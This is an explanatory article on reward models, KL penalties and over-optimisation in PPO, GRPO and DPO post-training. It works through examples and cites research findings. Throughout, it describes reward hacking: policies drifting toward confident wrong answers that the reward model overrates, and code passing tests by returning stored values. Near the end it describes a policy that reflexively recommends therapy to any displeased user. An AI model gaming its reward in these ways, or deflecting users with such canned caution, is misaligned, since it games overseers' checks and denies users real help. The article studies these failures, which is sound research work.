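# Reward shaping and KL-divergence control in PPO, GRPO and DPO post-training

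## The training objective, the reference model, and how PPO, GRPO and DPO use them

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to continue documents, mostly from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained Llama 3.1 model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

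Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then writes its own responses, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and two common algorithms for it are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains on a fixed set of comparisons between responses, without sampling and scoring new ones. In all three, the model being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*.

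The reward only approximates what the developers want, and training tends to push the policy towards outputs that the reward overrates. Developers limit this by reshaping the reward and by penalising the policy for moving away from a model they already trust.

### Where the reward comes from

Training optimises a score called the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, the measure of quality that developers care about but can rarely compute for every response. In experiments, a larger reward model held back from training often serves as the gold reward.

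For qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, developers have to learn a score from judgements. People, or another language model, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns scores that account for these choices. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

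$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted win rate of 50%. The higher-scoring response has a predicted win rate of 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) over the comparisons. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

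Such a score can be wrong for several reasons. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and a single hidden strength per response captures human preferences only crudely. The reward model also has to score responses unlike any in its training comparisons, because the policy keeps changing. Lambert's examples of the resulting problems are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that the policy repeats because they happened to get high scores through an accident of the reward model's training.

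When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a learned score. A rule extracts the final number from a solution and compares it with the known result, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert considers these verifiable rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models. Still, a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the correct final number, and code can pass the tests without solving the problem. One of Lambert's examples tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that only returned the stored values 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs would receive the full reward.

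The remaining common source of reward is a judge model, a language model that grades responses according to written instructions. It needs no extra training and can grade almost anything. But judge models have biases. GPT-4, for instance, tended to favour longer answers and answers similar to its own. Lambert reports that judge models have tended to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks of reward accuracy.

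### KL divergence and the shared objective

The trusted model from which training measures the policy's movement is the reference model. It is usually a frozen copy of the checkpoint where training starts, though some recipes replace it now and then. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

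Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled.

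KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The formula above is the reverse KL, the usual penalty in reinforcement learning. It averages over the policy's own responses and grows large when the policy often produces something the reference model would almost never produce. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows large when the policy stops producing something the reference model often does.

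Keeping the policy close to the reference model has a statistical justification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty holds the policy close to the kinds of text that the reward model learned from, which are also known to be reasonably well written. For text very unlike that, a high reward score is only weak evidence that a response is good.

Putting reward and penalty together gives the objective that PPO, GRPO and DPO share, at least in outline. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

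$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient β sets the price of movement: at β = 0.5, each nat of divergence costs half a point of reward.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to reach it. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

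Now multiply each reference probability by exp(*r*/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms of this definition and substituting for the reference probability turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

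The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this result as classical and lists methods from 2010 onwards that fit a policy to π\*. DPO made the result familiar to people who train language models much later.

In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". If one response scores higher than another by Δ, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(Δ/β). A response that the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Since the reward enters only as *r*/β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing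 the scale of the reward.

Without any penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate because it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes KL regularisation as a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy. This claim concerns the optimum, however, and a real training run can stop long before reaching it.

### A worked example with three responses

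Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is vague, B is correct and brief, and C is long, confident and wrong. The reward model correctly ranks A below B but overrates C.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

Before training, the mean proxy reward is 0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.31, and the mean gold reward is 0.29 − 0.01 = 0.28.

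Take β = 1. The multipliers exp(*r*/β) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.074, with a total *Z* of 1.562. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities 0.448, 0.505 and 0.047. The divergence is the sum of three terms:

- A: 0.448 × log(0.448/0.70) = −0.200
- B: 0.505 × log(0.505/0.29) = 0.280
- C: 0.047 × log(0.047/0.01) = 0.073

The total is 0.15 nats. The mean gold reward has risen to about 0.46 (0.505 − 0.047) because most of the probability that A lost went to B.

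At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.389 and 54.60. The products are 0.700, 2.143 and 0.546, *Z* is 3.389, and the three terms of the divergence are −0.252, 0.493 and 0.448. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 54.60 and 2,981, the products are 0.700, 15.83 and 29.81, and *Z* is 46.34. The probability of response C rises from 0.01 under the reference model to 0.643. The terms of the divergence are now −0.058, 0.056 and 2.678, so almost all of it comes from response C.

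| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 2.68 | 1.63 | −0.30 |

The proxy reward rises steadily down the table, while the gold reward climbs, levels off and then falls below its starting value. Over-optimisation begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. In this example, that happens at about 0.41 nats (β near 0.64), where the mean gold reward peaks at 0.50. The policy at β = 0.5 is therefore already past the peak, although its gold reward is slightly higher than at β = 1. Someone watching only the proxy reward would not notice the decline. Experiments with real models and a held-back gold reward have produced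 curves of the same general shape.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy could score just as well on new prompts, but the problem would remain because the proxy reward itself is wrong. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, as the policy does when it shifts towards C.

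The KL penalty contains no information about which response the reward model has overrated, so it helps in this example only because the reference model rarely produced C. If the reference model had produced C with probability 0.10 and A with probability 0.61, the optimum at β = 1 would have cut the mean gold reward from 0.19 to 0.02.

### How each method pursues the objective

PPO and GRPO approach the optimum by sampling responses and following estimated gradients. DPO fits the policy to the closed-form solution directly.

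**PPO.** Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Each round starts with a batch of responses from the rollout policy, a recent copy of the policy that stays fixed while the batch is in use. The reward model scores each complete response, and the score arrives at the last token. The KL penalty comes off the reward token by token:

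$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

A second network, the critic, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, penalties included. The difference between what followed and what the critic predicted is the advantage, *A*. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. (Most implementations smooth this estimate over several tokens, but the idea is the same.)

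PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and as it does so the policy drifts away from the copy that wrote the responses. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2. Say a token had probability 0.10 when the rollout policy wrote it and has 0.13 now, so that ρ is 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the expression equals 1.2, and a further increase in probability gains nothing; the gradient for that token is zero. If its advantage is −1, the expression equals −1.3 and the gradient survives, pushing the probability back down. Clipping thus removes the incentive to go further in a direction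 the policy has already taken, and leaves corrections alone.

**GRPO.** PPO's critic is typically another large language model, which takes memory and is hard to train well. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, drops it. The rollout policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

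If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all four responses are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that prompt. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) presents PPO and GRPO with the same symmetric clipping range but different advantages.

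The standard version of GRPO also moves the KL penalty. It no longer reduces the reward but stands as a separate term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -(\text{clipped advantage term}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

So the advantages reflect the reward alone. Because of this and the division by the standard deviation, the closed-form optimum describes GRPO less exactly. The usual theory concerns objectives that are linear in the reward, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO is structurally different. On a prompt where the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division multiplies the reward's effect by ten but leaves the penalty unchanged. The same β therefore constrains the policy less on some prompts than on others, and the three-response calculation is only an approximate guide to GRPO's behaviour.

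**DPO.** Here the starting point is the optimum itself. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

On its own this is of little use, since nobody can compute *Z* for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference *Z* cancels. *GVPO++* (2026) singles out this substitution as the way DPO avoids computing the normaliser. What remains is a loss on comparisons, where *y*⁺ is the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one:

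$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The term in brackets is the preference margin, which is how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy's log-probability is 0.554 higher than the reference model's for B and 0.446 lower for A. The margin is therefore 1.00, which equals the gap between their proxy rewards, and σ(1) reproduces the 73% preference rate.

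DPO training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. The gradient then raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs the policy still orders wrongly. In DPO, β sets how large a margin corresponds to a given strength of preference, rather than scaling a penalty on measured divergence during training as it does in PPO. To express a 73% preference, the policy needs a margin of 1 nat at β = 1 and 10 nats at β = 0.1. The theory assumes that the policy can reach the optimum and that the comparisons cover the responses that matter, but neither assumption fully holds in practice.

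DPO has no separate reward model, but β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit proxy reward. If annotators consistently preferred the confident wrong answer, DPO would learn that preference as readily as a reward model would. Lambert notes that DPO and its relatives remain prone to over-optimisation.

### The rollout policy is not the reference model

PPO and GRPO compare the current policy with two other models, the rollout policy and the reference model. Descriptions of the algorithms often confuse the two comparisons, partly because papers on reinforcement learning may call either model the "old" or "reference" policy. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives a GRPO objective that includes both. The clipped ratio divides the current policy's probability by the rollout policy's, and the KL term, which is estimated from samples at each token, uses the reference model's probability.

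Clipping keeps each batch of updates close to the rollout policy, because data from one policy is a poor guide to improving a very different one. After each batch, a fresh copy of the policy becomes the rollout policy and the ratio returns to 1, so clipping doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many batches. A token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten successive batches would end up 6.2 times more likely than at the start without ever leaving the clipping range. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so it grows as this drift accumulates.

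The KL penalty can also operate without clipping. If training takes a single gradient step on each batch, and the policy that generated the responses has exactly the current weights, then ρ equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Lambert reports that many language-model runs work this way, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. Tülu 3, however, used four update passes per batch for its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

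Confusing the two can also lead people to misread the evidence. Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. The penalty measured distance from the rollout policy, and the robots learned from scratch, with no pretrained model to stay near. The experiments therefore compared two ways of limiting the size of an update. They didn't test whether a language model should stay close to its reference model, although people sometimes take the results as a case against KL penalties in general.

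In the lecture on regularisation, Lambert describes 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no KL penalty to a reference model. These recipes still limit drift from the rollout policy by excluding tokens from the update when their probabilities under the current and rollout policies differ too much.

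## Deciding how far the model may move from the reference

In the three-response example, the best stopping point was at a KL divergence of about 0.41 nats. Training against a learned reward model tends to have a best stopping point too, but nobody knows in advance where it is. Developers guess at it when they set the KL budget, which is the total divergence from the reference model that a run may reach.

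It makes sense to choose the KL budget before the KL coefficient β, because doubling every reward score changes the effect of a given β but not the meaning of a budget in nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains that maximising the reward under a cap on the divergence gives the same reward-tilted policy as maximising the reward minus a penalty, for some β that depends on the cap. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to tune language models on human preferences chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it.

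### Nats per response and nats per token

A budget usually refers to whole responses, while training logs often show an average per token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence also adds up along the response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

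*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) states that, for responses of a fixed length, the divergence per response equals the mean divergence per token times the length. A budget of 20 nats per response is therefore an average of 0.05 nats per token in a 400-token answer and 0.005 in a 4,000-token chain of reasoning. Keeping the cap at 0.05 nats per token for the longer responses would allow 200 nats per response.

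When response lengths vary, the per-token divergence has to be averaged over all tokens in the batch. If one response has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.01, both have a divergence of 10 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures and multiplying by the mean length of 550 gives about 30.

Libraries differ in what they report. In Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the penalty is β times the per-token divergence summed over the response. The trainer also logs the divergence between consecutive policies, which concerns the rollout policy and is unrelated to the budget. For GRPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the logged divergence only as an average calculated on the completions, so it is worth checking the code before comparing this average with a per-response budget.

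Even a correct average per token does not show where the model moved. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Under *DAPO* (2025), a recipe related to GRPO that has no KL penalty, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions. Under SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe, the share was above 98%. The changes clustered at the start of responses and, less strongly, at the end. Substituting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens while the original model was generating progressively recovered the gains from training. An average of 0.05 nats per token can therefore mean a handful of large changes among hundreds of nearly unchanged tokens.

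### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A KL divergence of, say, 20 nats is easier to interpret by comparison with best-of-*n* sampling. Without any training, this method samples *n* responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger *n* means stronger selection and a distribution further from the reference model's.

The divergence has a simple formula. Give every response a rank *u* between 0 and 1, according to the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For a single sample, *u* is uniform. The highest of *n* samples has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and so

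$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| *n* | KL by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.9% |

The win rates follow from a bound of *n*/(*n*+1) and count wins by the proxy's own scores. They say nothing about the gold reward.

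*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-*n* returns the good one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at *n* = 1,000. The derivation above assumes that ranks vary continuously, which fails when the same response is sampled repeatedly. The formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, which is plausible for a long, open-ended answer. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Published curves that use the formula therefore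 overstate how far best-of-*n* moved from the reference to reach a given reward, and the method is at least as good as they show.

### The square-root law

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. If this pattern holds, doubling the reward gain requires four times as many nats of divergence.

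They explained it with a series expansion. Suppose training multiplies each reference probability by 1 + ε*g*(*y*), where *g* averages zero under the reference model and ε is small. The mean reward changes in proportion to ε. The divergence has its minimum at ε = 0, so it has no linear term and is about ε²E[*g*²]/2. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL. The three-response example follows this pattern quite well, even though its changes are large. Its gain in proxy reward divided by √KL is 0.74 at β = 1, 0.78 at β = 0.5 and 0.81 at β = 0.25.

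Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward. Mroueh proved a version of this. If the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then every policy satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

No algorithm can exceed this ceiling. When rewards are exactly normal, the tilted policy reaches it, shifting the mean reward by σ²/β with a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Setting that divergence to a chosen limit of *K* nats gives β = σ/√(2*K*) as a first guess, or 0.16 when σ is 1 and *K* is 20. Heavier tails add a term to the ceiling proportional to the divergence, which is one reason heavy-tailed reward errors are dangerous even when the limit is small.

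If the gold reward has such tails, the bound also limits how far it can fall, to σ√(2*K*) for a budget of *K* nats. That is two standard deviations at 2 nats and more than six at 20, so a budget of the size that reinforcement learning normally uses guarantees very little by itself. Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and reported divergences that typically stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats their penalty was 0.1 points of reward, a gap that corresponds to a 52% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

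### Where the gold reward peaks

The square-root law describes the proxy reward. The founding experiment on the gold reward is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring a decline in human approval would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO without a KL penalty and separately by best-of-*n*. They set the starting policy's mean score to zero and the gold scores' variance to one.

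In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* = √KL, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* is the early rate of improvement and *b* is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

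Setting the derivative to zero locates each peak. For best-of-*n*, *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), or *a*²/(4*b*²) nats. For reinforcement learning, *a* − *b* log *d* − *b* = 0, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b - 1)}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4 in the reinforcement learning curve, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is e³, or about 20 nats.

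| KL (nats) | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 148 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak. Substituting *d* = *u* *d*\* turns the formula into *R*\* *u*(1 − log *u*), so the fraction of the peak gain that a run achieves depends only on *u*. Stopping at half the peak divergence keeps 95% of the gain for any *a* and *b*. The location of the peak, however, is very sensitive to *b*. With *a* still at 1, changing *b* to 0.5 moves the peak to 7 nats, and changing it to 0.3 moves the peak to 106. Copying a budget from another run is therefore risky, and a developer who is unsure loses less by setting the budget too low than too high.

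Reward model size had the clearest effect on the peak. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for all the reward models, while *b* fell smoothly as the models grew, so larger reward models supported larger KL budgets and higher peaks. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons for four epochs made no difference.

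Policy size made little difference to the divergence at which gold reward peaked or to the gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covered only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less.

The gold reward falls instead of levelling off, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy would be noise (half, if the noise and the gold reward had equal variance), but the gold reward would keep rising.

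One sample question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, and averages over many questions are much smoother. But the gold reward is itself a model with errors, as its rating of the pothole answer illustrates. The curves measure the gap between the proxy model and the larger gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

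### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. They concluded that, for the gold reward, the penalty was equivalent to stopping early.

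If that holds in general, the important decision is the size of the budget, and stopping the run there would work as well as enforcing it with a penalty. But Gao and colleagues tested this in only one setting, and they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs also included PPO's own restraint on drift from the rollout policy throughout, which slowed the growth of the divergence and, for reasons they could not explain, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

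Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds of training should yield more gold reward from the same KL budget. If *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, and the distances *d* add up across rounds, then splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *bd* log *k* to the gold reward. In the illustration, four rounds would add 2.5 to a peak of 1.79. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become short.

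### Growing the budget with the number of comparisons

That left open how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approached the question with a stripped-down model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons and a budget of *K* nats. Then the gain Δ in gold reward over the reference policy satisfies

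$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

or roughly σ√(2 min(*K*, log(*pM*))). The proof has two short parts:

- **The budget.** For any function *f*, its mean under the policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the mean of e^*f* under the reference model. Taking *f* to be *t* times the reward above average gives Δ ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. The best choice of *t* makes the right-hand side σ√(2*K*), which is the square-root law again.
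- **The data.** *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. A response that appears in no comparison is worth the average as far as anyone can tell, so choosing it gains nothing in expectation. The most a policy can do is pick the best of about 2*pM* normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)) above the average.

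Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, with or without noise in the labels. They advise letting the KL budget grow like log(*pM*). With *p* = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the data term is 7.6 nats and the ceiling is 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, they rise to 9.9 nats and 4.5σ. Nobody can measure *p* directly, so in practice the rule is only useful for scaling the budget, by adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

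The bound implies that increasing the KL budget beyond this point brings no further gain in gold reward. It does not imply a decline, and none occurs in the constructed cases, where the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data. The risk of a decline comes from worse proxies, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (*M*). They then applied best-of-*N* with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80% for √*M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. The returns to more data clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain, because √(log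 *M*) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but log *M* fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice about where to put the budget rests on the theory.

The paper checks its simplifying assumption of a normal distribution on four sample prompts. In all four, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, so very good responses were rarer than a normal curve would suggest. Assuming independence may be the bigger simplification. In the model, learning that one response is good reveals nothing about similar responses, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. The single number *p* has to represent all of that generalisation. The experiment also used no human annotators and trained no policy. Besides best-of-*N*, it reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to imitate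 the reward-tilted optimum, which limits the KL divergence to log 8,192, or about 9 nats per response, a limit that PPO runs often far exceed.

### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

Reaching 20 nats with best-of-*n* would take more than a billion samples per prompt, according to the formula for its divergence. A PPO run that reaches 20 nats has applied far less selection than that. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-*n* searches close to the reference model, and its divergence grows with log *n*. Each PPO step starts where the previous one ended, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

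KL divergence measures changes in probability regardless of their consequences, so much of the divergence that PPO accumulates may have nothing to do with the reward. If the reference model opens 1% of its responses with "Certainly" and the policy learns to do so every time, the habit adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, even if it has no effect on the reward. Conversely, if the reference model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to a question, a policy that always answers "yes" has moved by only 0.69 nats but reversed half of the answers.

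Two versions of PPO can differ in the same way. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compared standard training with ABC, which distributes the reward over the tokens of a response. ABC achieved a higher reward at almost every level of divergence. Standard training reached a large divergence and then came partly back as it converged, so a rule that stops the run the first time it reaches the divergence budget could have ended it too soon.

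An average over prompts can also mislead. At one stage, Bai and colleagues' policy recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of what the reward model had seen in training, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The run had gone too far on one kind of prompt and not far enough on the other, so no single KL budget would have suited both. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

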